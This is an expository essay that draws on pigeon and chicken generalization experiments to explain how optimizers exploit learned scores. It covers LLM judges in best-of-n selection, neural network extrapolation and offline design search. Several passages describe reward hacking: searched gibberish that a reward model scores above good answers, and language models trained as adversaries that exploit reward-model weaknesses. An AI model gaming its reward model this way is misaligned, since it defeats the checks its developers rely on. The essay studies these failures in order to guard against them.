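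- **Matching** divides responses in proportion to the rewards each option has produced.
- **Maximizing** always takes the option with the higher score.

The race model can produce both proportional choice and maximizing, depending on how the delays before a peck are distributed. If a bird's chance of pecking at each moment doesn't depend on how long it has waited, the chance that A wins the race is A's response rate divided by the sum of both rates. This is proportional choice with response rates as the scores. If the delays hardly vary, the faster option wins every time, which is maximizing.

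Matching comes from a 1961 experiment by Richard Herrnstein, described in *Choice Between Stimuli Associated with Different Histories of Reinforcement when Presented Separately* (vom Saal, 1969). Pigeons could peck a red key or a white key, and each key delivered grain at its own irregular intervals. Herrnstein varied how the grain was split between the keys, and each key's share of the pecks came close to its share of the grain. If one key delivers grain every 2.25 minutes on average and the other every 4.5 minutes, the first supplies two thirds of the grain and should get about two thirds of the pecks. The birds had a reason to keep visiting the key that delivered grain less often, because grain became more likely there while they pecked at the other. Matching here therefore need not mean that pigeons would divide their choices the same way elsewhere.

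For pairs of stimuli from Spence's curve, three of these rules give the first stimulus the following shares, calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Pair | Scores | Proportional | Softmax (β = 10) | Maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 against 0 (S+) | 0.69 and 0.64 | 52% | 63% | 100% |
| −0.5 against −1 | 0.69 and 0.53 | 57% | 84% | 100% |
| −3 against −4 | 0.0109 and 0.0003 | 97% | 53% | 100% |

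The top row shows the small gain typical of peak shift. Under proportional choice, an animal offered this pair a hundred times would pick the displaced stimulus about 52 times, which only a long experiment could distinguish from indifference. A maximizer would pick it every time, however slight the preference.

The bottom row shows that a pair can be easy under one rule and hard under another. Proportional choice depends on the ratio of the scores, so it gives a near-certain reversal even for two stimuli that barely draw a response. Softmax depends on the difference between the scores, so it gives nearly even odds. Softmax seems to fit the animals in Kuenne's review better, since their choices drifted towards chance at a distance. A maximizer still picks −3 every time, because it acts on any difference, however small.

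AI developers often use softmax and maximizing in sequence. They usually fit a reward model to human comparisons by assuming that people choose by the softmax rule. If people prefer one kind of answer to another 52% of the time, a well-fitted reward model with β = 1 scores the preferred kind about 0.08 higher. Best-of-n then picks the highest-scoring answer, so when the two kinds are otherwise equal, the slightly preferred kind wins every time, rather than 52% of the time.

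This sort of optimizer is built to choose the output with the stronger response, which here means the higher score. The reward model scores each output separately, so comparing outputs side by side can't change their ranking the way it did with Sachs's pigeons. A forecast of what the optimizer will select can still be wrong. Someone who knows only that the scores are broadly accurate may expect the search to select good outputs, even when the scores rank the competing outputs poorly.

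### A judge that scores well and chooses badly

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem in language models that act as judges by scoring another model's answers. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores, which stood in for the true quality of the answers.

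Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would take as a sign that the judge was good enough to use. But the judge's top-scoring answer for each prompt was the best of the four only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Selecting by the judge's scores achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random selection, a figure that Landesberg calls recovery.

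The overall correlation reflects differences between prompts as well as differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose there are two prompts, one easy and one hard, with two answers each. The true scores are 80 and 84 for the easy prompt and 30 and 34 for the hard one. A judge gives 84 and 80 to the easy pair, and 34 and 30 to the hard pair. The correlation over all four answers is 0.99 because the judge can tell which prompt is easy, but the judge picks the worse answer to both prompts.

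Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same point in a formula. They write a judge's score as the sum of the answer's quality, an offset that is the same for every answer to that prompt, and an error that depends on the answer. Subtracting one candidate's score from another's removes the offset, so it cannot affect which candidate wins, but the errors remain. Averaging several judges reduces the errors that differ from judge to judge but not any error they all share.

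In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The same problem can arise in animal experiments. If some pigeons peck fast at everything and others peck slowly, two measures of their pecking may agree closely across birds without showing which colour any one bird would choose.

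The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Choosing the highest score doesn't distinguish between tied answers, so the selection among them was random. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the expected quality of the selected answer is about 0.74, however well the judge does on other prompts.

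Landesberg adjusted the judges' scores with a curve that improved their fit to the reference scores without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed, as one would expect, because a maximizer uses only the order of the scores.

A test with easy comparisons can be just as misleading. When Landesberg added answers from a model that had been told to be unhelpful, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at choosing among the original four. Similarly, a generalization gradient may separate green from yellow perfectly without showing which of two greens a bird would choose. An optimizer faces the second kind of choice, because its options compete near the top of the curve.

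Some judges did much better than others. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 reached a correlation of 0.70 among answers to the same prompt and a recovery of 69.4%, while Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.23 and 18.6%. For all five judges compared, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts, so the usual check of overall correlation overstated how well each judge distinguished between answers to the same prompt.

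Landesberg also asked the original judge to compare answers directly instead of scoring each one alone. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised both recovery figures. Still, the judge could evidently distinguish between many answers it had scored the same, much as Sachs's pigeons showed a preference between angles that their responses to single angles did not reveal. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring, both for GPT-5 and for a smaller model, when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers and accounted for the extra computation.

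The reference scores only approximate quality, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. Landesberg's judges chose among existing answers, most of them from ordinary, helpful models. They made these mistakes without any search pushing towards unfamiliar answers, which a learned score may misjudge in other ways.

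## How trained networks score inputs far from their training data

A search with more freedom than Landesberg's judges had can reach options unlike anything in the training data, where its selection depends on how the learned score behaves. For neural networks, two well-known results seem to conflict. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output of a simple kind of network turns into a straight line as the input moves away from the data. If that line slopes upward, an optimizer will follow it to an extreme. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that the outputs of deep networks drift back towards one constant value as inputs become less familiar, and an optimizer gains little by leaving the training range if its score does the same.

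### Why simple networks continue in a straight line

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Plotted against a single input, a ReLU unit's output is a flat line joined to a sloping one. A network with one layer of these units adds up many such bent lines, so its output is a straight line beyond the last bend.

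Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained a network of eight ReLU units on points from the parabola y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1. The network fitted the parabola closely in that range, but between 1 and 2 its output continued in a straight line below the parabola. A line that continued at the parabola's slope at x = 1 would reach 3 at x = 2, where the parabola reaches 4. The network did much better outside the training range when Pastore and Carnini also gave it x² as an input, because y is a linear function of x².

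The bends explain why a ReLU network's output must eventually become straight, and Xu and colleagues' theorem describes how quickly this happens. For a two-layer ReLU network trained to minimize squared error, the slope of the output along any direction from the origin, where every input is zero, approaches a fixed value. The gap between the slope and that value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin, so going ten times as far cuts the largest possible gap to about a tenth. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, but experiments with ordinary networks of various widths and depths agreed with it. Straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation.

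Each direction has its own β, which can be positive or negative. Such a network fitted to Hanson's whole curve of pecks against wavelength should keep the interior peak and continue downward on both sides, because the curve slopes down at both ends of the data. If the café owner's ratings were still rising at 100 grams of sugar, the predictions of a network fitted to them would keep rising without limit. With many inputs there are many directions, and a positive β in any one of them leaves the score with no maximum.

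Xu and colleagues also proved that if the true relation is linear and the training data surround the origin in every direction, the network will learn the relation correctly everywhere, given enough data. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when they held one input constant during training or kept some inputs on one side of zero. Photographs of animals can have the same gap. If every camel in the collection stands in a desert, the network may extrapolate wrongly to camels on grass.

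The shape of a network's output far from the training data depends on its activation function. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a network with the tanh activation, which levels off for large sums, approaches a constant far from the data, and it extends the straight-line result to several relatives of ReLU. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, note that the sigmoid, which also levels off, behaves like tanh. The receptors in the overlap model have a similar ceiling on their activity.

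A score that levels off may still have no interior peak, however. If the score goes 0.90, 0.99, 0.999 and so on as the input moves outward, it never exceeds 1 but also never decreases, so an optimizer would keep moving the input outward.

### Why deep networks drift towards an average

The constant in Kang and colleagues' study is the best prediction a network could make if it had to ignore its input. Training minimizes a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. If the training outputs are y₁ to y_N and L is the loss, the constant is the value c that minimizes

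(1/N) [L(c, y₁) + L(c, y₂) + … + L(c, y_N)]

For squared error, the constant c is the average training output. For a network that sorts pictures into classes, c is the share of training pictures in each class. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that both networks and people learn something close to this constant early in training, before they learn to tell the inputs apart.

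Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, skin images, faces and product reviews. They then tested the networks on less familiar inputs, such as blurred faces, or sketches in place of photographs. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate, simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training ones. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the original network's predictions tended to be to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions, and for both image networks and a small language model.

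Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly only to the few patterns of activity that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that overlap little with these, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. By the end, the biases supply most of the output, and in the networks they examined, the biases alone gave a prediction close to the constant.

When a network's predictions move towards an average on unfamiliar inputs, a system that acts on them can become more cautious. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for assigning a picture to each of ten classes, or for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. Naming a class without looking at the picture would lose 3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy was to abstain. As the pictures became noisier, the network's predicted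 rewards moved towards these averages, and a rule that took the option with the highest predicted reward abstained more often. That rule is a small optimizer, but it chose only among eleven fixed options, and nothing searched for pictures that would produce a high prediction.

### How both results can be true

Xu and colleagues made inputs larger, while Kang and colleagues used inputs of a different kind. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every input value by a thousand multiplies the output by a thousand. An unfamiliar picture might score 0.02, consistent with the shrinking signal, but would score 20 if its pixel values were multiplied by a thousand. Kang and colleagues' pictures could not be scaled up this way because pixels have a maximum brightness.

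Layer normalization rescales the activity in a layer, separately for each input, so that large and small inputs produce activity of about the same overall size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit as inputs move farther from the data. With a single normalized layer anywhere in the network, the average output over random starting weights stays within a bound, whatever the training set and however distant the input. In their tests on small networks, those without layer normalization continued whatever trend the data had at the edge of the training range, while the normalized ones soon levelled off.

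The guaranteed bound grows with the number of training examples and may be far above any score in the data. It also depends on the training method. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalization can fit its training data perfectly and still have weights that produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

Reward models are usually transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and transformers normally contain some form of normalization. Their inputs are also sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up the way numerical inputs can. A reward model's score is therefore unlikely to keep rising in a straight line forever, but the model can still give its highest scores to text that is nothing like its training data.

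Transformers fit neither pattern neatly. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained to continue examples of linear functions with inputs between 0 and 1. Their accuracy dropped sharply on inputs between −1 and 0, although these had the same range of magnitudes and the functions were still linear. The paper also reports abrupt failures when a familiar kind of line produced values in a gap left out of training.

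Unfamiliar text may add activity inside a language model instead of reducing it. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into separate concepts. Unfamiliar prompts, including ones with subtle typing errors, activated more irrelevant concepts than familiar prompts did. The signal could still shrink overall, because the number of active concepts is different from the total strength of the activity. But each irrelevant concept could raise or lower a score.

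Some learned functions remain accurate far from their training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies a class of functions with very many input variables and finds that errors outside the training range keep shrinking as the training data grow, even when the test inputs are far from the training ones. The result covers only that class and a specified region, so anyone relying on it for a reward model would first have to show that human preferences have the structure it requires.

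### Typical unfamiliar inputs and the ones a search finds

Kang and colleagues' main result is about averages over whole datasets. Suppose a score function gives ten of a million unfamiliar options a score of 50 and the rest a score near 5. The average is still close to 5. A random sample of a thousand options would probably contain none of the ten, but a thorough search for the highest score would return one of them.

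Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits with a standard method that nudges every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error. The altered images were less familiar than the originals, yet the predictions moved away from the constant, and the signal inside the network grew instead of shrinking. Kang and colleagues suggest that the method steers images towards the few patterns that the layers respond to strongly.

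Predictions sometimes fail to drift towards the constant even when no search has chosen the inputs. As Kang and colleagues added random specks to photographs of faces, a network that estimated age predicted higher and higher ages. They guess that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the same faces moved the predictions towards the constant. A search for the face with the highest predicted age might therefore add specks rather than blur.

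Reward models can score random inputs and inputs found by search very differently. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading reward model gave random strings of tokens about −3.4 on average and good answers about 17.5, but gave gibberish found by search about 33.6 or 43.8, depending on the type of search. Someone who tested the model only on random strings would have concluded that it reliably penalizes nonsense. Training a language model against a reward model also involves a search, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes the language model as an adversary that tries to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

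### What a curve along one property misses

Simple arithmetic shows how a search can find much more than a random sample. Suppose a score depends on 10,000 features and rises by 0.01 for each unit increase in any one of them. The length of a step is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the features. Many different steps have length 1.

| Step of length 1 | Change in each feature | Change in score |
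|---|---|---|
| Along one feature | 1 in that feature, 0 in the rest | 0.01 |
| In a random direction | About 0.01, up or down at random | Usually within 0.02 of zero |
| In the best joint direction | 0.01 upward in every feature | 1 |

The last step has length 1 because 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. It gains 0.01 × 0.01 from each of the 10,000 features, for a total of 1. That is a hundred times the gain from an equally long step along any single feature. With n features of equal slope, the best joint step gains √n times as much as an equally long step along one of them.

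An experimenter who measured a gradient along any one of these features would find it almost flat, and might conclude that an optimizer had little to gain. Random steps would also reveal little, because their upward and downward changes nearly cancel. The optimizer finds the large gain because it can use all the slopes at once, or can learn them by trial and error.

The joint step also changes each feature by only 0.01. If every feature varied by at least one unit in the training data, each could still have an ordinary value after the step, and checking the features one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. But the training data probably never included that combination of values.

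A real network's slopes change from place to place, so the gain would not continue at this rate indefinitely. A pigeon's key light also has only a handful of adjustable properties. With three equally important properties, the best joint step gains only about 1.7 times as much as a step of the same length along one. The problem is much worse for pictures, texts and molecules, which have many more properties to adjust.

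### Searching for better designs without testing them

Engineers use offline model-based design when they want a better protein or material but can't make and test many candidates. They fit a network to designs that someone has already measured, then search for a design that the network scores highly. The simplest search is gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a design's features in the direction that raises the score fastest. Nobody tests a new design until the search is over.

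*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collected eight tasks of this kind. One dataset contains 21,263 superconductors, each described by 86 numbers, and the goal is to find a material that superconducts at a higher temperature. Another contains 25,009 body plans for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, each described by 60 numbers, and the goal is to find one that runs fast. In the main comparison, each method proposed 128 designs, and its result was the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs.

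One method in the comparison tries to make the learned score safe to climb. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, had noticed that a search mostly goes wrong where the network scores a design too highly. So during training they repeatedly run the search themselves. They start from designs in the dataset, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current version of the network, and look at where the steps lead. They then minimize

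squared error on the data + α × (average score where the search ended − average score on the data)

The first term keeps the scores accurate on measured designs. The second lowers scores wherever the search has gone and raises them on the data, and α sets its strength. If α is too small, the network still overrates bad designs, and if it is too large, the search can never leave the data. The final search starts from the best measured design and again takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has corrected the scores. This training in effect gives the score function an interior peak that ordinary training may not provide.

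The benchmark's results for plain gradient ascent and for conservative models were as follows. Higher is better.

| Task | Features per design | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant body | 60 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 56 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper robot controller | 5,126 | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
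| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| Drug molecule | 31 | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| Neural network layout | 64 | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |

The Ant result is the clearest failure. Plain gradient ascent started from the 128 best robots in the dataset, including the one that scored 0.565. After 200 steps, the best of the 128 scored 0.293 on average. Gradient ascent also ended below the best measured design on the drug task and, by small margins, on two other tasks.

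On the remaining four tasks, plain gradient ascent beat the best measured design, and for superconductors it did better than any other method in the comparison. The number of features doesn't explain the difference, since the controller task has by far the most. The superconductor result needs some caution because nobody made the proposed materials, and their "true" temperatures came from another fitted model, which experts had designed and trained on more data. Still, a search that leaves the training range can find real improvements. Small effects across many features can add up to a large gain as well as a large error, so if the learned slopes are right, a search does best by following all of them at once.

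The conservative model beat the best measured design on all eight tasks, though sometimes narrowly. In the original 2021 tests, which used seven tasks, its average score was 0.985. Plain gradient ascent averaged 0.750, and the runner-up, which ran gradient ascent on the average score from five networks, reached 0.852. Most of the lead over the runner-up came from the Ant and Hopper tasks. Conservative models' results also stayed good as the search took more steps, so they depended less on when it stopped. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies a related idea to text. It trains a language model to find unusual responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low, and treats these responses as probable errors, much as conservative training treats the designs at the end of its own searches.

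An optimizer needs a model to order designs correctly more than it needs accurate scores, as Landesberg's judges illustrated. A more recent method, from *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), therefore trains a network mainly to rank the top fifth of the measured designs above the rest. On five of the *Design-Bench* tasks, the method had the best average rank among recent methods. It scored 0.506 on superconductors, well above the conservative model, but its score of 0.941 on Ant was no improvement.

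Lyu and colleagues trained networks on the worst 60% of the points from a mathematical test function. Every method they compared, including those that ranked better, made more ranking errors as the test points moved further from the data. They conclude that when the best designs are far enough from the data, no offline method can avoid scoring some designs too highly. Their supporting theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, which can be high even when the error is low. A simpler reason to expect such errors is that two possible true functions can agree on every measured design but differ on a distant one, and only an assumption about the function or a new measurement can decide between them.

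### When a one-property curve is informative

A curve that varies only one part of a design can mislead, as one of the *Design-Bench* robots shows. Trabucco and colleagues varied the angle at the base of D'Kitty's front right leg and kept the other 55 numbers describing its body fixed. A slight change in the angle made the robot much worse. That curve might suggest that the angle was already about right and that a search should leave it alone, even though a search can change the rest of the body as well.

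The curve becomes informative if the search can change only the property on the horizontal axis. A machine that could adjust the wavelength of Hanson's key light, and nothing else, would need only the wavelength curve. It also helps if the score is additive, which means that each property contributes its own amount, regardless of the others:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

When the score is additive, the best value of each property doesn't depend on the others, so someone could measure the curves one at a time and combine their peaks. Trabucco and colleagues use this case to explain how a search can beat every design in its dataset. The data may contain the best value of each property without containing all of them in one design. Many nearly flat curves can still add up to a large gain, as in the example with 10,000 features, but their sum gives the correct total.

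Many scores are not additive, so it is worth checking whether a given one is. Suppose the café owner's formula gives its highest rating at 80 grams of sugar when a litre contains two lemons, and at 120 grams when it contains four. A sugar curve measured with two lemons peaks at 80 grams, well within the range the owner has tried. If four-lemon lemonade has the higher rating overall, a tool that can vary both ingredients will recommend 120 grams, which is outside that range. The owner could discover this by measuring the sugar curve again with four lemons. With thousands of ingredients, there would be far too many combinations to try, so it would make more sense to measure the score along the path the search takes.

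## Experiments in which a search climbed a learned response

Hanson showed every pigeon the same 13 wavelengths. Other researchers have used the responses to choose the next stimuli. They keep the stimuli that draw the strongest response, change them slightly and test again. This is a search over a learned response, so the results are directly relevant to what an optimizer would select. The responses have come from simulated birds, live chickens, brain cells and a computer model of the human brain.

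### Simulated birds with long tails

Biologists began this work to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. Darwin thought these ornaments evolve because females prefer them, but he took the preference for granted. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, argued that the preference is a by-product of recognition. They claimed that any mechanism that recognizes signals has biases that favour males with exaggerated signals.

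Enquist and Arak's evidence came from small neural networks that stood in for females. In *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, Kamo (2000) describes each network as having a retina of 36 cells, a middle layer of ten units and one output unit that accepted or rejected a male. The males were crude bird shapes made of filled squares. Enquist and Arak trained the networks to accept a bird with a tail two squares long and reject one with a tail one square long. The trained networks responded more strongly to longer tails, even tails longer than any in training. Enquist and Arak concluded that such a bias could drive the evolution of exaggerated ornaments.

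Kamo and two colleagues rebuilt the network and trained it on the same bird shapes for 10,000 generations. In each generation, 20 networks classified 150 images apiece, and the ten most accurate were each copied twice, with small random changes. The final networks accepted the two-square tail 98.1% of the time and the one-square tail 2.6% of the time. They also often accepted a three-square tail, but significantly less often than the two-square one. In tests with intermediate lengths, acceptance also peaked at exactly two squares. Kamo concluded that Enquist and Arak had trained their networks badly and that their result was wrong.

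An acceptance rate of 98.1% leaves little room for improvement, which could have hidden a slight preference for longer tails, but it can't explain why the longer tail did worse. Kamo also had to guess at parts of the original training procedure, and some of the details affected the results. The networks learned to reject random patterns as well as the wrong bird. When all the random patterns had only two filled squares, the networks accepted a bird with extra-long wings about as often as the correct bird. Whether a network of this kind prefers an exaggerated signal therefore depends on what else it has learned to reject.

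A second model by Enquist and Arak, published in 1994, was also sensitive to how it was set up. Coloured patterns evolved alongside the networks that had to recognize them from different positions and angles, and the winning patterns were bright and symmetrical. Bullock and Cliff reproduced this result in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, then reduced the steps in which the patterns rotated from 90 degrees to 22.5. Steps of 90 degrees favour a design that looks the same after a quarter turn. With the smaller steps, the winners became nearly uniform patches of a single colour. The symmetry had come from the conditions the designers set, because the search found whatever was easiest to recognize under them.

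The colours in Bullock and Cliff's runs also moved towards the limits of the available range. Each square had a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, and any value that mutated past a limit was set back to it. Evolved patterns ended up close to pure colours such as green, blue or yellow, in which every value is at one limit or the other. Which pure colour evolved depended partly on the network's random starting weights, so someone could have predicted that the search would go to an extreme, but not which one.

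### A critic's simulation and a moving peak

Kamo lists Dawkins and Guilford among the critics who found such tiny networks too simplistic as models. In 1995 the two argued that these networks may not work like real recognition systems, and that their responses to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or the unusually strong reactions some animals have to exaggerated stimuli. They did not object to more sophisticated networks, which capture known properties of real vision.

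Peak shift implies that an optimizer would choose a stimulus only slightly displaced from the training stimulus. A simple network that adds up filled squares might instead respond more strongly as more squares are filled, and a search over its responses would then move much further from the training stimulus.

Kamo, who had failed to reproduce the 1993 result, later found exaggeration in a new simulation with Stefano Ghirlanda and Enquist. Their paper, *The evolution of signal form* (2003), argues that biases in recognition can make signals exaggerated even when exaggeration is costly. Each signal had ten elements with values from 0 to 1. Every element was 0 in the S− and began at 0.02 in the S+, so the two were hard to tell apart.

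In one version, every generation had a new network with random weights, which learned to respond at 0.9 to the current S+ and at about 0.1 to the S−. After a fixed amount of training, the network was shown the S+ and a slightly mutated copy. Whichever drew a response closer to 0.9 became the next generation's S+. With 500 rounds of training per generation, all ten elements of the signal rose to 1 within hundreds of generations and stopped there only because 1 was the maximum allowed. In another version, the networks passed on their weights to the next generation. Signals also became highly exaggerated, but this took tens of thousands of generations.

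Exaggeration stopped earlier when it was penalized. Kamo subtracted the average of the squared element values from a signal's score, so a signal at 0.5 throughout lost 0.25 points and a signal at 1 throughout lost a whole point. A perfect response from the network added only one point, so the most extreme signal could never score above zero. The signals settled at an intermediate level, beyond which the penalty would have grown more than the response.

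A new network learned the current signal in every generation, and this can carry a search much further than one learned curve would. In the earlier example of Spence's theory, with the S+ at 0 and the S− at 1, a search stops at −0.35. If a new animal is then trained with −0.35 as its S+ and the same S−, its curve peaks 0.27 further out. The next three steps are 0.21, 0.17 and 0.13, which puts the fifth animal's peak at −1.13. The steps shrink but never reach zero, and after a hundred animals the peak is about two and a half units from the original S+.

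The sequence has no stopping point, even though every curve in it has an interior peak. A perfect maximizer would take each step, but real animals would probably stall fairly early because the gains soon become tiny. The fifth animal's response at its peak is only about 1% stronger than its response to the stimulus it trained on, so it would often choose the wrong one. Predictions of where a search will end should therefore account for whether the learner trains again on what the search has selected.

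### Chickens that chose the next signal

The other answer to the critics was to replace the simulated receiver with a real animal. Forkman and Enquist (2000), in *A method for simulating signal evolution using real animals*, showed hens several patterns on a computer screen, some of which earned a reward. The rewarded patterns differed from the unrewarded ones in one property, and differed slightly from one another in that same property. The set of rewarded patterns shifted toward the ones the hens favoured.

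In one experiment, the rewarded patterns gradually became more different from the unrewarded one, as the theory predicted. A second, similar experiment was less conclusive because of ceiling and floor effects, in which a measurement or stimulus is too near one end of its range to move further. Because the hens earned rewards for choosing the new patterns, the experiment resembles the sequence of retrained animals, and a small peak shift at each stage could be enough to explain the drift.

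In *Testing the receiver bias hypothesis empirically with ‘virtual evolution’*, Jansson and Enquist (2005) had chickens choose between stimuli by pecking at a screen. The experimenters discarded the rejected versions, changed the preferred one further in the direction the chicken had indicated, and showed the result to the next chicken. They ran this process separately for a signal's length, intensity and area. All three became exaggerated well beyond what the chickens needed to tell the signal from the alternative.

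*Evolution of signal form*, Jansson's thesis on these experiments, adds that signals became exaggerated even though the procedure penalized exaggeration. Chickens that had trained with the stimuli reversed preferred less exaggerated signals, so the direction of the preference came from what the birds had learned rather than from a general liking for big, bright things. The bias was strongest for intensity, where it persisted despite extensive training.

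This is good evidence that a search guided by real animals can leave the training range, but weaker evidence that the same would happen with any learned response. Length, area and intensity are all intensity dimensions, where rising curves are common. An equivalent experiment with pitch or the tilt of a line would be a harder test of the inference. There is some doubt about classifying the third property this way, because researchers who study bird colours have objected that certain chicken experiments described changes in hue as changes in intensity. If that applies here, the third property was a rearrangement dimension, and the result is more impressive.

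The procedure also contributed to the result, because each chicken only had to show which direction it preferred, and the experimenters then made the next change in that direction. No chicken had to find an extreme signal or respond to one without intermediate steps. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between a rising curve, relational choice of the kind Köhler proposed, and a small peak shift that recurs in each new bird.

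The signals became considerably exaggerated, but they might eventually have leveled off, either because the birds no longer preferred a larger signal or because the screen had no room for one. Forkman and Enquist's second experiment shows that the limits of a display can be a problem in practice. It is safe to conclude from the chicken results that exaggeration went past the point of usefulness, but they don't establish a natural stopping point.

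A search that can change several properties may not exaggerate them equally. *Biased generalization of salient traits drives the evolution of warning signals* used chickens as predators and found that more noticeable differences between types of prey produced a stronger bias in how the birds generalized. Selection would therefore act most strongly on the trait the birds noticed most, and a generalization gradient measured on a less noticeable trait would underestimate how much the prey's appearance could change.

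Ninnes (2015), in *Colour signalling in widowbirds and bishops*, altered the plumage of wild and captive African birds in which males use colour to intimidate rivals. In a species with yellow markings, males given red ones were more likely to keep their territories. Among southern red bishops, males made redder than normal were more likely to win or hold a territory. These results are some evidence that rivals react to hues beyond the usual range, but Ninnes compared a few fixed treatments and did not search for the most effective colour.

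When yellow-crowned bishops repeatedly faced reddened rivals at a feeder, the rivals' large initial advantage shrank quickly. Ninnes suggests that birds stop giving way to a threatening colour when nothing confirms the threat. A living receiver can therefore change its response during a search, whereas the reward models described earlier give the same text the same score every time unless someone retrains them.

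### Images bred to excite a cell

To find out what a brain cell responds to, neuroscientists usually show an animal a set of pictures and note which one makes the cell fire fastest. But the best picture in the set may be far from the best possible one. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes a search method called XDream that evolves new images instead of choosing from a fixed set.

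XDream starts with 20 random codes, each a list of numbers that an image-generating network turns into a picture. Each code's score is the cell's response to its picture. XDream then combines pairs of codes to make new ones, choosing the parents by a softmax rule that favors higher scores. With the usual settings, a code that scores one standard deviation above another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. XDream also makes random changes to the new codes, then repeats the cycle.

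Xiao and Kreiman tested the method mostly on units in artificial networks, because recording from living cells is slow. For an output unit in CaffeNet, a network that classifies photographs, they ran 500 generations of 20 pictures, or 10,000 presentations in all. The unit's response rose quickly and levelled off at around generation 300. The best final picture produced a response of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train the network. Nearly all the units tested, in several networks, responded more to a bred image than to any photograph in ImageNet.

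The winning images exaggerated natural features without forming natural objects. For a unit that detects loudspeakers, the best photograph showed a loudspeaker, while the bred image had parts that resembled one but depicted nothing realistic. Searches from different random starts reached similar scores, and their winners shared colours and shapes but differed in detail, so the unit's response determined much of the winner's appearance.

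The levelling off might mean that the search had reached the unit's highest possible response, or only that this method had stopped finding improvements. Xiao and Kreiman checked by starting some searches from the photographs a unit responded to most and others from those it responded to least. For units in an early layer, the starting point made no difference to the final score. In later layers, the better start led to somewhat higher scores, so those searches had probably not reached the maximum in 10,000 presentations. On an artificial problem with a known maximum, however, XDream usually came very close to it. The score at which a search levels off is therefore a rough guide to the unit's maximum, and is more reliable for some units than for others.

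The image generator also restricted the search, because it was trained on photographs and its pictures tended to contain their shapes and textures. When Xiao and Kreiman let the search adjust pixels directly, it did poorly in most layers, though it worked as well as the other methods for units in the early layer. A generator trained on photographs seems both to help a search find high-scoring images and to make those images look more natural than they otherwise might.

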